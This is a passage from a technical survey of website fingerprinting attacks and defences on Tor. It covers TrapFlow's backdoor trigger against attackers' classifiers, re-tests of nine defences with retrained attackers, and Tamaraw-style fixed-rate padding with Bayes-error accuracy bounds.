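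The example also shows that a defence that relies on a secret can add more packets than necessary. Its two versions add an average of 10 packets per trace. Padding both sites to 20 packets gives the same 50% while adding an average of only 5, and needs no secret.

Other designers have looked for perturbations that survive adversarial training. Dolos, by Shan and colleagues (2021), inserts precomputed patterns of dummy packets that depend on a secret held by the user. It should therefore be tested against an attacker trained on patterns from many secrets. ALERT, a later defence, also computes its padding without seeing the trace, and its designers present it as resistant to adversarial training. The equivalent test for ALERT is to train the attacker on output from many runs of its generator. Mathews and colleagues re-tested nine defences, but not AWA, Dolos or ALERT.

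### TrapFlow: a trap for the attacker's training

TrapFlow is designed to exploit the attacker's retraining. It uses a backdoor, a pattern in the training data that makes a model give a particular answer whenever the pattern appears later.

The defender chooses one site as the target, say a popular search engine. A Tor exit relay, which can see where traffic is going, inserts a trigger made of several bursts of dummy incoming cells into visits to that site. An attacker who collects new training data records the trigger only in traces labelled with the search engine, so the model learns to associate the trigger with the search engine. The relay then inserts the trigger into visits to other sites, and the model labels them all as the search engine. The defender doesn't need to change any labels, and couldn't, because the attacker labels their own traces.

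Small triggers have little effect on a model's training. *TrapFlow* therefore adds up to 20,000 dummy cells in seven bursts, chosen to make the altered trace as different as possible from the original. One version plans the bursts using the whole trace. A more practical version adds no delay and places the bursts at random positions, using a small network to set the length of each one from the traffic so far.

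On 95 sites, the practical version reduced Deep Fingerprinting from 98.8% to 3.9%, with 74% bandwidth overhead. RF, an attack that counts packets in fixed time slots, fell from 99.0% to 5.8%. In a test on the live Tor network with 100 sites, four attacks scored between 2.2% and 12.1%, but the overhead rose to about 104%.

The designers also tested four ways an attacker could respond: deleting incoming cells at random positions, filtering out traces that looked abnormal, training for longer, and fine-tuning the model on a small amount of clean traffic.

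| Attacker's response | Deep Fingerprinting | RF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| Delete incoming cells | 14.1% | 8.7% |
| Filter abnormal traces | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Train for longer | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Fine-tune on clean traffic | 28.5% | 22.1% |

Fine-tuning worked best, so the designers gave the trigger some of the statistical features of the target site's traffic. A model that unlearns the new trigger should also lose some of its ability to recognise the target. Against this version, fine-tuning reached only 9.6% for Deep Fingerprinting and 9.2% for RF.

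Training on TrapFlow's data lowered the attacks' scores, which is strange because the best retrained attacker can never do worse than a static one. Deep Fingerprinting scored 11.9% and RF 17.1% when trained only on clean traffic, but 2.8% and 4.7% in the same comparison when the training data included the trigger.

This happens because the attacker in the poisoning procedure trains on traces in which only the target site carries the trigger, then has to classify traces in which other sites carry it too. The attacker is therefore not retrained in the sense used for Mockingbird or BANP, where training and test traces went through the same defence. None of the four responses adds training traces in which other sites carry the trigger.

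An attacker could collect traces containing TrapFlow's trigger by visiting the protected sites. TrapFlow's deployment plan puts the trigger into every visit to a protected site, and an exit relay can't tell an attacker's visits from a user's because Tor hides who is visiting. The attacker would then have correctly labelled traces with the trigger from all the protected sites. The trigger would no longer be associated with only one site, so a model could learn to ignore it.

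*TrapFlow* argues that retraining would fail because randomly placed bursts are hard to learn and because retraining strengthens the link between trigger and target. But that link depends on the trigger being much more common in the target's training traces than in other sites' traces. The reported experiments do not include an attacker who trains on correctly labelled, triggered traces from every site.

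Results for FRONT, a simpler defence, suggest that this attacker could do well. FRONT adds random dummy packets, mostly early in the page load. In the same comparison, with a similar overhead of 79%, Deep Fingerprinting still scored 86.2% against FRONT and RF scored 96.8%. TrapFlow pads traffic differently, however. A single burst of nearly 3,000 dummy cells would fill more than half of the 5,000 packets that Deep Fingerprinting normally reads, so an attacker might need a network with a longer input.

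TrapFlow may still protect its users for a while. If the relay first marks only the target site and later marks the others, an attacker who retrained in between will misclassify visits until their next routine retraining.

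## Nine Tor defences re-tested with stronger attackers

Using traffic they collected in 2021 and 2022, Mathews and colleagues re-tested nine Tor defences, including BANP, whose padding a retrained network learned to ignore. The defences' designers had published them between 2018 and 2021, and outsiders had checked few of them closely. Most protected users less than their designers had reported, usually because the attacker in the original test lacked something a real one could have, such as the right settings, a newer model or more training data.

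### The data and the training rule

Earlier tests mostly used only each site's home page. For their dataset, BigEnough, Mathews and colleagues visited ten pages on each of 95 popular sites, 20 times per page, for a total of 200 traces per site. The home pages of 19,000 other sites provide the unmonitored traffic for open-world tests. Subpages make the attacker's task harder, since an article and a front page on the same site share a label but may produce different traffic. The best attack on undefended traces reached 95.1% accuracy, while Deep Fingerprinting had reached 98.3% on home pages with five times as many traces per site.

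The attacker in these tests always trains on the defence's latest output. The researchers first set aside some traces for testing. They then ran the designers' own code with the same settings on the training and test traces, and trained a new model until it stopped improving. For some randomised defences, they ran the code several times on each training trace. Because they had already removed the test traces, no test visit could reappear in the training data with different padding. They relied mostly on Tik-Tok, the version of Deep Fingerprinting that also uses packet times.

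The table compares the designers' claims with the new results. Accuracy figures are for the closed world, and recall figures are for the open world with each attack tuned for high precision.

| Defence | Designers' claim | Re-tested accuracy | Re-tested recall | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFD | Under 15% accuracy | 94.2% | 92% | 54% bandwidth |
| BANP | 16% accuracy | 89.6% | 99% | 20% bandwidth, 411% time |
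| FRONT | 43% recall, 71% precision | 81.8% | 71% | 48% bandwidth |
| BiMorphing | 19% accuracy | 81.0% | 93% | 61% bandwidth |
| Spring | 46% recall | 80.0% | 93% | 93% bandwidth |
| Interspace | 35% recall | 76.1% | 69% | 98% bandwidth |
| HyWF | 36% accuracy | 56.8% | 17% | None |
| DynaFlow | 45% accuracy | 38.3% | 4% | 141% bandwidth, 6% time |
| TrafficSliver | Under 16% accuracy | 5.4% | 1% | None |

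Precision was between 96% and 99% in the new tests, except for TrafficSliver, where it was 50%. For BiMorphing, the paper's overview gives 78.1% accuracy, but its detailed results give 81.0%.

The claims and the new results are not strictly comparable, because each design team used its own data and attacks. For example, at the same precision, recall against Spring was 93% on BigEnough but only 41% on GoodEnough, an older dataset from Spring's own designer. In BigEnough, nine tenths of the monitored pages are subpages while all the unmonitored ones are home pages, so a model may partly be distinguishing subpages from home pages. GoodEnough's unmonitored pages came from links on Reddit, few of which probably lead to home pages. The 80.0% accuracy is therefore better evidence of Spring's weakness than the increase in recall.

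The overheads also depend on the averaging method. If a defence adds 1,000 dummy packets to a page of 100 packets and 1,000 to a page of 10,000, total traffic grows by 20%, but the average growth per page is 505%. The table uses totals, which large pages dominate. Averaged per page, FRONT's overhead is 339% instead of 48%, and Interspace's is 214% instead of 98%.

### The wrong settings and an old attack

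DFD lengthens every burst by a random percentage, between 25% and 75% at its default settings. A burst of 40 packets grows to between 50 and 70, and a burst of 4 to between 5 and 7. Large bursts are still much longer than small ones, so it is surprising that no attack in the designers' tests exceeded 15%.

In those tests, the attacker trained on traces in which every burst grew by the same fixed percentage, but was tested on traces in which the percentage varied. When Mathews and colleagues used the default settings for both training and testing, the attacker's accuracy was within a point of its accuracy on undefended traces. They also attribute this result to packet timing, which DFD doesn't hide. Because they changed the settings and the use of timing together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

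A defender probably can't recreate the mismatch by keeping the settings private, because an attacker who doesn't know them can train on many settings and lose little. In *Subverting Website Fingerprinting Defenses with Robust Traffic Representation*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this with WTF-PAD. They trained attacks on a mixture of traces made with five different distributions of waiting times, then tested on each distribution separately. Deep Fingerprinting scored between 79% and 92%, and their own newer attack stayed above 96% on all five.

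The BiMorphing paper had a different omission. It didn't test the defence against a deep network, although Deep Fingerprinting had come out the year before. BiMorphing picks another site as a target, draws burst sizes and timings from that site's usual traffic, and pads the real bursts to match. It can't shrink a burst that is already too large. The paper reported 19% accuracy for CUMUL, an attack with hand-made features. In the re-test, Tik-Tok reached 81% on BigEnough and 91% on GoodEnough.

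### Extra copies of randomised defences

Spring and Interspace descend from WTF-PAD. A genetic algorithm produced Spring over several months, starting from ten random padding programs and keeping those that worked best. Interspace is a hand-adjusted version of Spring with more randomness. On each connection, for example, the relay has an even chance of running Spring's padding program or a different, handmade one.

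Against both, Mathews and colleagues used packet times and up to 20 defended copies of each training trace. They rounded the times to 10 milliseconds because the simulator's timestamps were more precise than a real network would produce and might have revealed the padding.

FRONT draws the times of its dummy packets from a distribution that rises quickly and then tails off, and it redraws the distribution for every visit. Mathews and colleagues suspected that networks were memorising particular padded traces instead of learning to discount the padding, so they changed the order of training to prevent this. The network began with a few sites and many padded variants of each trace. Every few epochs (passes through the training data), they added more real traces and reduced the number of variants of each. The network had therefore learned roughly what FRONT's noise looks like before it was trained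 on the full variety of sites.

Extra copies help because a defended trace varies between visits as the page and network change, and also because the defence draws new random numbers. An attacker with 200 recorded visits to a site and 20 defended copies of each has 4,000 examples of the defence's randomness but still only 200 examples of how the page and network vary. The copies are therefore most useful against defences with complicated randomness. DFD's noise is simple enough that the attack needed no extra copies.

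A separate study gives a rough measure of the effect. Holland, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *DeTorrent*, ran Tik-Tok on BigEnough against three of the same defences, with only one defended copy of each trace:

| Defence | One copy per trace | With extra copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 51.4% | 80.0% | 28.6 points |
| Interspace | 44.9% | 76.1% | 31.2 points |
| FRONT | 54.3% | 81.8% | 27.5 points |
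| DeTorrent | 31.9% | 48.2% | 16.3 points |

For the first three defences, the results with extra copies come from Mathews and colleagues, whose training also differed in other ways, especially against FRONT. The last row is a cleaner comparison because Holland and colleagues ran both tests and changed only the number of copies, from one to ten.

They designed their own defence, DeTorrent, with retraining in mind. A generator network sets how many dummy packets to send in each of 256 time intervals, without access to future traffic. For each interval, it receives the number of real packets in the previous one and some random noise, and it keeps a memory of earlier intervals. A second network, the discriminator, receives the padded trace and tries to reconstruct the original. The two train in alternation, so the generator always trains against a discriminator that has adapted to its recent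 padding.

The discriminator doesn't name a site. It predicts an embedding, a list of numbers that a third network has learned to assign so that traces from the same site get similar lists. If x is the original trace, E(x) its embedding, z the noise, G the generator's padding and D the discriminator's prediction, the discriminator tries to minimise

‖D(x + G(z, x)) − E(x)‖

and the generator tries to maximise it. Holland and colleagues chose this because a generator that only had to cause a wrong label could push each trace just across the boundary between two sites. A retrained model would simply redraw the boundary, as happened with the perturbations that Rahman and colleagues computed before Mockingbird.

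With 99% bandwidth overhead, DeTorrent held Tik-Tok to 31.9% accuracy, the lowest figure in their comparison. Using ten copies of each trace raised that accuracy by half. Holland and colleagues conclude that a motivated attacker would probably use this method against both DeTorrent and FRONT. More real data also helps the attacker. On the older home-page dataset, with 1,000 traces per site and one copy of each, Tik-Tok reached 79.5% against DeTorrent and 85.2% against FRONT at a similar overhead. DeTorrent still did better, but much of its apparent strength on BigEnough came from the small number of traces and the variety of subpages.

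Holland and colleagues also ran DeTorrent on live Tor traffic, where Tik-Tok's accuracy was only 21.5%. That test used 250 sites with 100 visits to each, so the attacker had more sites to tell apart and fewer examples of each.

### Changing what the network reads

Attackers need a different description of the traffic for some defences. Mathews and colleagues used average packet gaps against DynaFlow and reached 38%. DynaFlow's designers had reported 45%, but the lower figure doesn't mean that the defence did better than claimed, because results can vary widely between datasets. The earlier attempt with hand-made features reached only 18% on BigEnough but 71% on the 2017 home-page traces that Sirinam and Juarez had used, perhaps because BigEnough has shorter pages and several pages per site. DynaFlow still gave the best protection of the defences that don't split traffic, but it also added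 the most bandwidth.

Shen and colleagues looked for a description of traffic that would work against many defences at once. They found that the number of packets per second, which Rahman and colleagues had already seen survive WTF-PAD, survives FRONT as well. Their attack, Robust Fingerprinting, builds on this:

1. It divides the first 80 seconds of a page load into slots of 44 milliseconds, about 1,800 in all.
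2. It counts the outgoing and incoming packets in each slot, which gives a matrix with two rows.
3. A convolutional network, trained on defended traffic, reads the matrix much as it would read an image.

This helps because one dummy packet near the start of a trace shifts every later packet by one position in a list of packet directions, but adds 1 to only a single count in the matrix. A short delay often leaves the matrix unchanged, because the packet still falls in the same slot.

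Shen and colleagues compared the attack with older ones on home pages, with 1,000 traces per site for most defences. They retrained every attack on each defence:

| Defence | Deep Fingerprinting | Tik-Tok | Robust Fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| WTF-PAD | 90.9% | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| FRONT | 76.9% | 84.8% | 93.3% |
| Walkie-Talkie (live network) | 71.0% | 72.9% | 93.9% |
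| RegulaTor | 21.0% | 47.1% | 67.4% |
| Tamaraw | 6.9% | 6.9% | 8.5% |

The attack's largest gains were against defences that had seemed effective. Against FRONT, with 103% bandwidth overhead, it scored only 5.5 points lower than on undefended traffic. RegulaTor, which reshapes traffic into standard surges that gradually fade, gave about 20 points less protection than it had against the best earlier attack. Only the fixed-rate defence Tamaraw was almost unaffected. The Walkie-Talkie test used traces that Rahman and colleagues had recorded on the live network, and the attack only had to identify which of the 100 sensitive sites the user had visited.

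Robust Fingerprinting depends on timing, so its accuracy falls when connection speed changes. When Shen and colleagues trained it on the fastest 90% of traces and tested it on the slowest 10%, its accuracy against FRONT was 64.1%, still the highest of the attacks they tried. They also proposed a defence that reduced their attack's accuracy to 52.6%, but they call this preliminary because they did not consider attackers who adapt to the defence.

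Later work supports counting packets in time windows. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Single Perspective*, gave each trace one of three defences at random (WTF-PAD, FRONT or Walkie-Talkie) and trained eleven attacks on the mixture. By their grouping, attacks that read only packet directions scored between 32% and 70%. Attacks that also used packet times scored 89% to 90%, and those that summarised traffic in time windows scored about 95% to 96%. An attacker evidently doesn't need a separate model for each defence. Holland (2024), in *Tor Traffic Analysis*, also reports that a network that reads several descriptions of a trace at once is significantly more accurate on defended traffic.

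A recent test shows how much stronger FRONT can look against a more limited attacker. The small network in *Local Order Matters* uses only packet directions and trains on 350 traces per site with an ordinary processor. It reached 54.2% against FRONT when given the first 5,000 cells, and 27.6% when given the first 1,000. The attack does well for its size, and the paper does not claim that it rivals larger ones. But a designer who tested FRONT with this network alone would report a drop of about 40 points from undefended traffic, compared with 5.5 points with Robust Fingerprinting.

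### Traffic split over several paths

Attackers had the lowest accuracy against TrafficSliver in the re-test, although it adds no dummy packets or deliberate delays. It splits a page's traffic across up to five guards, so a malicious guard sees only its own share, and the middle relay rejoins the traffic. The strongest version sends cells in batches of varying size and picks a guard at random for each batch, with some guards more likely to be picked than others. HyWF splits traffic across two internet connections, such as home Wi-Fi and a mobile network.

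The fragment that one guard sees is still real traffic with real timing, so a model can learn from it. Mathews and colleagues reached 57% accuracy against HyWF, partly by training on ten copies of each trace, while HyWF's designers had reported 36% on other data. Against TrafficSliver, using 16 copies raised accuracy from 22% to 41% on simulated splits of the GoodEnough traces. But when they ran TrafficSliver's software on the real Tor network and recorded new traces, accuracy was only 5%.

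Mathews and colleagues offer three explanations for the difference. The new dataset has 95 sites instead of 50. They could not make extra copies from traffic that had already been split on the network. The real paths also had different delays, which disturbed the order and timing of packets.

The 5% should be compared with the simulated 22%, since neither attacker had extra copies. Some of the drop from 22% to 5% comes from the change of sites, since HyWF, which was simulated on both datasets, fell from 78% to 57%. The same proportional fall would take TrafficSliver from 22% to about 16%. Real network delays probably explain much of the remaining drop to 5%, an advantage for TrafficSliver that no simulation would have revealed.

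But the attacker also had too little data. When Shen and colleagues simulated TrafficSliver on home pages with 1,000 traces per site, Tik-Tok reached 57.6% without extra copies and Robust Fingerprinting reached 79.7%. They also tested a version that sends incoming and outgoing packets by separate paths. Deep Fingerprinting uses only packet directions, so its input became a row of identical symbols and it scored 20.7%, while Robust Fingerprinting scored 95.7%. Beckerle, Magnusson and Pulls (2022) also developed improved attacks on traffic splitting in *Splitting Hairs and Network Traces*.

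An attacker can easily get more real data. Pages in BigEnough took an average of 28 seconds to load, so 1,000 visits to each of 95 sites would take one machine about a month, or ten machines three days. The attacker's own client also sees all five paths, so they could rejoin the traffic from each visit and split it again in simulation. This would bring back the extra copies, if not the exact delays. A study can also collect a large dataset from a guard's position. Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026) assembled over 800,000 traces this way in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, although most users' traffic in that setting is unlabelled.

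The 5% is therefore the result for Tik-Tok with at most 200 real traces per site, while the 79.7% comes from a better attack with many simulated traces. An attacker with many traces from the real network would probably score between the two.

None of this applies to an eavesdropper who sees every path. With TrafficSliver, all five connections leave the user's computer over the same internet line, so the internet provider can recombine them. Because the defence adds no padding, the recombined traffic should be close to an undefended trace, on which attacks reach about 95%. HyWF prevents this only if different companies run the two connections, and even then someone near the user with both a Wi-Fi and a mobile antenna could capture both.

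Mathews and colleagues therefore tried combining splitting with padding. Against an attacker who sees one of two paths, Interspace followed by splitting reduced accuracy to about 30%. FRONT barely helped when the software padded the traffic before splitting it, with accuracy still at 50% to 59%. Splitting first and padding each path separately reduced accuracy to between 29% and 37%, with the same maximum number of dummy packets. An internet provider that rejoins the paths faces little more than the padding, and Tik-Tok reached 76.1% accuracy against Interspace alone.

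## Fixed-rate traffic and bounds on every possible attacker

Every re-test so far measures only the success of the best attack tried, and a newer model may do better. An upper limit on attackers' success must hold even for attacks nobody has invented. A designer can set such a limit by making visits to many sites produce exactly the same trace, so that no classifier can tell them apart. On Tor this means fixing the size, order and timing of every packet, which adds a lot of delay and extra traffic.

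### Sending at a constant rate

BuFLO, which Dyer and colleagues proposed in 2012, sends packets on a fixed schedule whatever the page contains. At its stronger settings, it works like this:

1. The user's computer and a cooperating proxy each send one packet of 1,500 bytes every 20 milliseconds.
2. If real data is waiting, the packet carries it. Otherwise the packet is a dummy.
3. Both sides continue for at least 10 seconds. If the page needs longer, they carry on until it has loaded.

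A page that finishes in 4 seconds and one that finishes in 9 both produce 500 packets in each direction, at the same times. But a page that needs 12 seconds produces 600 and one that needs 13 produces 650, so an attacker can tell them apart by length. Cai, Nithyanand and colleagues found in *A Systematic Approach to Developing and Evaluating Website Fingerprinting Defenses* (2014) that pages often ran past the 10-second minimum. A longer minimum would cover more pages but add dummy packets to every short one.

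Their own defence, Tamaraw, keeps the constant rate but changes how a trace ends. Each side sends dummy packets until its packet count reaches the next multiple of a parameter L, for example 100. Tamaraw also uses smaller packets, and it sets a different rate for each direction because a page load brings in far more data than it sends out. In one configuration, an incoming packet arrives every 6 milliseconds and an outgoing one leaves every 20.

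Suppose a page finishes loading after 7.5 seconds. By then 1,250 packets have come in and 375 have gone out, and Tamaraw pads these totals to 1,300 and 400. A page that takes 7.7 seconds reaches 1,283 and 385, which also become 1,300 and 400, so the two traces are identical. A page that takes 7.9 seconds has passed 1,300 incoming packets and goes up to 1,400. The two totals are all that an attacker can learn, since the schedule fixes everything else. (DynaFlow, whose rate can change during a load, leaks a little more.)

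The Tamaraw simulations assumed that both ends know when a page has finished loading. A real proxy would have to guess, perhaps by treating a long enough run of dummy packets as the end.

### From identical traces to a limit on accuracy

Let S be a group of sites that all produce the same defended trace. If the user visits them equally often, each has a probability of 1/|S| given that trace, so the best possible guess is right 1/|S| of the time. As in the two-site example, more data and repeated visits don't help, as long as the page itself stays the same. For n equally likely sites that fall into k groups, the average accuracy of the best attacker is

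Σ_j (|S_j| / n) · (1 / |S_j|) = k / n

This is the same formula as for retrained accuracy, with one possible trace per group. Cai and colleagues call a defence ε-secure if no attacker's accuracy exceeds ε. They distinguish security on average from security for every site, and report the average. A site that is alone in its group gets no protection, however low the attacker's average accuracy is.

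They loaded each of 800 popular sites once, simulated the defences on the recorded traffic and counted the groups. The group counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Defence | Bandwidth overhead | Highest possible accuracy | Groups among 800 sites | Overhead compared with theoretical minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BuFLO | 199% | 41.5% | 332 | 1,965 times |
| Tamaraw | 199% | 3.4% | 27 | 31.3 times |
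| Tamaraw | 687% | 0.4% | 3 | 6.9 times |

At the same bandwidth, the limit for Tamaraw is about a twelfth of the limit for BuFLO. However, in a separate test on 100 pages, a Tamaraw configuration with 123% bandwidth overhead had a time overhead of about 320%, so pages took more than four times as long to load. Another configuration had 18 groups, and so a limit of 2.25%, at 130% bandwidth overhead. Both its limit and its bandwidth overhead were lower than those of the 199% configuration, probably because it sends packets more slowly. Slower sending means fewer dummy packets and smaller totals that fall into fewer groups, but the user waits longer.

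The theoretical minimum in the last column comes from a deliberately weak attacker who sees only the total size of each page load. Any defence that stops every attacker must also stop this one, so it needs at least enough padding to hide sizes. The way to do this with the least padding is to sort the sites by size, split the list into groups of neighbours and pad each site to the largest in its group. For four pages of 10, 12, 30 and 36 packets, two groups raise the total from 88 packets to 96, an overhead of 9%, and limit the attacker to 50% accuracy. A single group limits the attacker to 25% but needs 144 packets, an overhead of 64%.

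For longer lists, Cai and colleagues find the best cuts step by step. If s_i is the size of the i-th smallest site, the lowest cost of dividing the first i sites into j groups is

C(j, i) = min over m < i of [ C(j − 1, m) + (i − m) · s_i ]

No real defence is likely to reach this minimum, which assumes that page sizes never change and that the defender knows them all in advance. Still, the 31-fold gap suggested that choosing groups deliberately could save a lot of traffic.

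### Why attacks have passed 3.4%

Retrained attackers have since identified well over 3.4% of visits under Tamaraw. Robust Fingerprinting reached 8.5% in tests by Shen and colleagues. *Lightening the Load* lists 25.3%, by the LASERBEAK attack, as the strongest published result. In a 2026 replication of Deep Fingerprinting at Stanford University, Deepashree Kedia measured 26.1% against Tamaraw and 31.7% against BuFLO.

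None of these results contradicts the proof, because 3.4% is the limit for one set of 800 sites. Later studies often use 95 sites, and if those were spread over the same 27 groups, the limit would be 27/95, or 28%, with no change to the defence. The 2014 traffic also came from an ordinary wired connection instead of Tor, and each study uses its own sending rates and value of L.

The accuracy limit also depends on how groups are counted. Real pages vary between visits, so Cherubin applied the 2014 method to 100 pages with 90 loads each. It gave a limit of 9% for Tamaraw, but the older attack VNG++ reached 13.4%, which he suspects was due to noise in the data. The method had also let its ideal attacker see only the packet counts. When he added the packet times, the limit rose to 89%, because tiny timing differences made nearly every trace unique. The method treats two traces as either identical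 or perfectly distinguishable, which suits a simulated schedule better than recorded traffic.

### Estimating the lowest possible error

Cherubin therefore estimated the Bayes error from defended traces, without analysing how the defence works. He used a simple nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new trace the label of the most similar training trace.

Suppose that 80% of defended traces with a certain shape come from site A and 20% from site B. The best classifier labels them all A and is wrong 20% of the time. With enough training data, the nearest neighbour of a new trace has practically the same shape, so it also has a 0.8 probability of coming from A. A nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong when the two traces come from different sites, which happens with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32% of the time. With unlimited data, its error is never more than twice the lowest possible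 error.

That makes it possible to work backwards. Cover and Hart proved the general inequality in 1967. If R_NN is the nearest-neighbour error and R* the Bayes error for n sites, then

R* ≥ ((n − 1)/n) · [ 1 − √(1 − (n/(n − 1)) · R_NN) ]

With two sites and R_NN = 32%, this gives exactly 20%. With 100 sites and R_NN = 50%, the calculation is

(100/99) × 0.5 ≈ 0.505

√(1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.7035

R* ≥ 0.99 × (1 − 0.7035) ≈ 0.293

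The best classifier is therefore wrong at least 29.3% of the time, so no attack that uses the same features can exceed about 70.7% accuracy.

The inequality holds only in the limit of unlimited data. With too few traces, the nearest neighbour may be quite different from the new trace, which raises R_NN and makes the defence look safer than it is. Nobody can prove in general how many traces are enough. Cherubin checked that the estimate levelled off as he added data and that it stayed below the error of real attacks. The inequality also requires the attacker's and victim's traces to come from the same distribution.

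The features are a bigger limitation. Computing features from a trace can discard information but never add any, so

R*(full trace) ≤ R*(features)

A lower limit on the right-hand side doesn't imply one on the left, so an attacker who reads something outside the chosen features may do much better, just as attackers used packet timing to exceed Walkie-Talkie's 50% cap. (Linear erasure, a way of removing information from neural networks, has a different restriction, since its guarantee covers only linear classifiers.) Cherubin also tried the estimate on full traces, but 9,000 traces were too few. The estimated error was higher than with hand-made features, which can't be true of the real Bayes error.

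Using the best hand-made features for each defence, he estimated that attackers could reach at most 31% accuracy against Tamaraw, 43% against BuFLO and 51% against WTF-PAD. Feature sets had barely improved since 2014, which he took as a sign that these limits might be hard to beat. A year later Deep Fingerprinting, which learns its own features, reached 90.7% against WTF-PAD. This doesn't disprove the 51% limit for his data, because the two studies used different traces and padding settings, but it shows that a few years without better hand-made features were poor evidence that no better features existed.

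Averages also hide how exposed some pages are. Cherubin considered an attacker who only has to decide whether a visit was to one particular page, a task where guessing is wrong half the time. Against Tamaraw, the estimated minimum error averaged 12.7% over all the pages but was only 2.9% for the most exposed one. No other defence did better for its most exposed page.

### What leaked bits add to accuracy

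*Measuring Information Leakage in Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses* proposes measuring how much an attacker learns even when the top guess is wrong. Its tool, WeFDE, estimates the mutual information between the site Y and a set of features F:

I(Y; F) = H(Y) − H(Y | F)

H(Y) is the uncertainty before the attacker sees anything, which is 6.64 bits for 100 equally likely sites, and H(Y | F) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. To calculate H(Y | F), WeFDE estimates how likely each feature value is for each site by placing a small smooth curve over every observed value and adding the curves up. This doesn't work for thousands of features at once, so the tool drops near-duplicates, groups related features and handles each group separately. None of 3,043 features taken from the literature leaked more than 3.45 bits on its own.

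Two defences can both hold the best attacker to 50% accuracy among 100 sites and still leak different amounts of information. The first always leaves two equally likely candidates, as Walkie-Talkie was meant to, and leaks 5.64 bits. The second leaves one candidate with a probability of 50% and the other 99 sharing the rest equally, and leaks only 2.33 bits. An attacker who knows something else about the user gains far more from the first.

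The WeFDE paper calculates that, for a classifier with accuracy α among n sites, the leak can vary by (1 − α) · log₂(n − 1) bits. With 100 sites, this range is 0.33 bits wide at 95% accuracy, but at 5% accuracy it runs from 0.06 to 6.36 bits. The paper raises the same objection to Cherubin's estimate, since a Bayes error is also a count of wrong first guesses.

This overstates the case against the Bayes error. To leak 6.36 bits at 5% accuracy, a classifier would need each of its wrong answers to always stand for the same other site. A retrained attacker would swap the labels and be right 95% of the time. If 5% really is the best possible accuracy, the leak can't exceed log₂(nα), which is log₂ 5 or 2.3 bits. Much of the range therefore comes from bad classifiers, which a good estimate of the Bayes error already rules out. A measure in bits still adds information, because it distinguishes the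 two 50% defences.

WeFDE's results were a useful warning about WTF-PAD. They showed an unusually large leak in features that designers of earlier attacks already knew about, which is consistent with the 90% accuracy that Deep Fingerprinting reached. But like the Bayes error estimate, WeFDE measures only the features that someone has chosen, so a low figure would not have shown that the defence was secure.

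### Choosing the groups

Tamaraw groups pages that happen to round up to the same totals. *Effective Attacks and Provable Defenses for Website Fingerprinting* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2014) instead deliberately groups similar pages and gives each group a shared packet sequence, called a supersequence, that contains every member's packets in order. If one page's packets go out, in, in, out and another's go out, in, out, in, the supersequence out, in, in, out, in covers both by adding one dummy packet to each.

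Wang and colleagues show that the shortest such sequence uses the least bandwidth of any deterministic defence for those groups, where a deterministic defence always pads the same trace in the same way. Finding this sequence for many long traces is difficult, so they approximate it. They prefer deterministic padding because an attacker who links several visits to the same page can partly cancel out random padding.

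A supersequence exists only for pages the designers recorded beforehand. Palette, a 2024 defence that also groups similar sites and shapes traffic as the page loads, has the same restriction and no explicit formula for its limit. According to *Lightening the Load*, the strongest published attacks reach 29% against supersequences and 36% against Palette.

*Lightening the Load* itself proposes Adaptive Tamaraw, which uses groups where it can and ordinary Tamaraw everywhere else. The designers prepare the groups in advance:

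1. They sort the recorded visits to each page into a few recurring patterns, since advertisements and other changing content can make the same page load in quite different ways.
2. They combine patterns from different pages into groups of at least k. At each step, they add the pattern that leaves the best possible attacker with the lowest accuracy.
3. For each group, they look for sending rates that cost less than the general ones.

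When a user loads a page, the defence starts at Tamaraw's general rates. As the page loads, the defence runs a classifier, itself a website fingerprinting attack, on the first part of the traffic to identify the group. If the classifier succeeds, the defence switches to that group's lower-overhead rates. Every trace in a group switches at the same moment, so the timing of the switch reveals the group but not which member of the group the trace is.

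The proof assumes that the attacker knows the group. Traces in a group that end at the same length are then identical, and the best guess is the site that produced the largest number of them. If 4 of 10 such traces come from one site and 3 each from two others, the attacker is right 40% of the time. Averaging over all lengths and groups gives the overall limit on the attacker's accuracy.

Smaller groups reduce overhead more but give weaker protection. With traces padded to multiples of 1,000 packets, plain Tamaraw had overheads of 258% in bandwidth and 199% in time. Groups of at least two patterns reduced these to 223% and 135%, a combined saving of 99 percentage points, which is the figure in the paper's abstract. Groups of at least 30 limited attackers to under 17% accuracy, but with overheads of 248% and 150%. With groups of seven and padding to multiples of 100, the accuracy limit was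 about 45%, and the overheads fell only from 158% and 83% to 144% and 74%.

The designers also retrained four attacks on traffic defended at this middle setting, using four pairs of general rates. The calculated limits on attack accuracy ranged from 35% to 43%. Robust Fingerprinting came closest, with 33% to 40%, and no attack exceeded its limit. The gap of 2 to 5 points means that the limit is realistic and that an attacker can already use nearly all of what the defence leaks. These accuracies are higher than the 25.3% listed for plain Tamaraw, so some of the saving probably comes from weaker protection.

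The limit applies to the recorded traces, and the proof assumes that each visit is placed in the correct group. In tests, the classifier chose the right group for 81% of visits, a wrong one for 9% and none for 10%. An attacker who used the time of the switch and the new rates still stayed below the limit in all 33 configurations tested, which is reassuring, though the proof does not guarantee it.

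Adaptive Tamaraw loses most of its bandwidth saving over plain Tamaraw on pages that its designers have never recorded. If pages may load at most 10% more slowly, plain Tamaraw needs at least 279% extra bandwidth, while Adaptive Tamaraw needs 227% for sites it was prepared for and 277% for the rest.

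## Defences on live networks

In most of these tests, researchers trained and tested the attackers on traffic they had recorded themselves, usually by having a script load the same pages repeatedly. A real attacker can also train on scripted traffic, but has to classify traffic from people. Laboratory accuracy predicts success on a live network only if scripted visits resemble human ones, sites change little between training and attack, and visits to monitored sites are common enough for most alarms to be correct. Nearly all the evidence on these conditions comes from undefended traffic.

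### Scripted and human browsing

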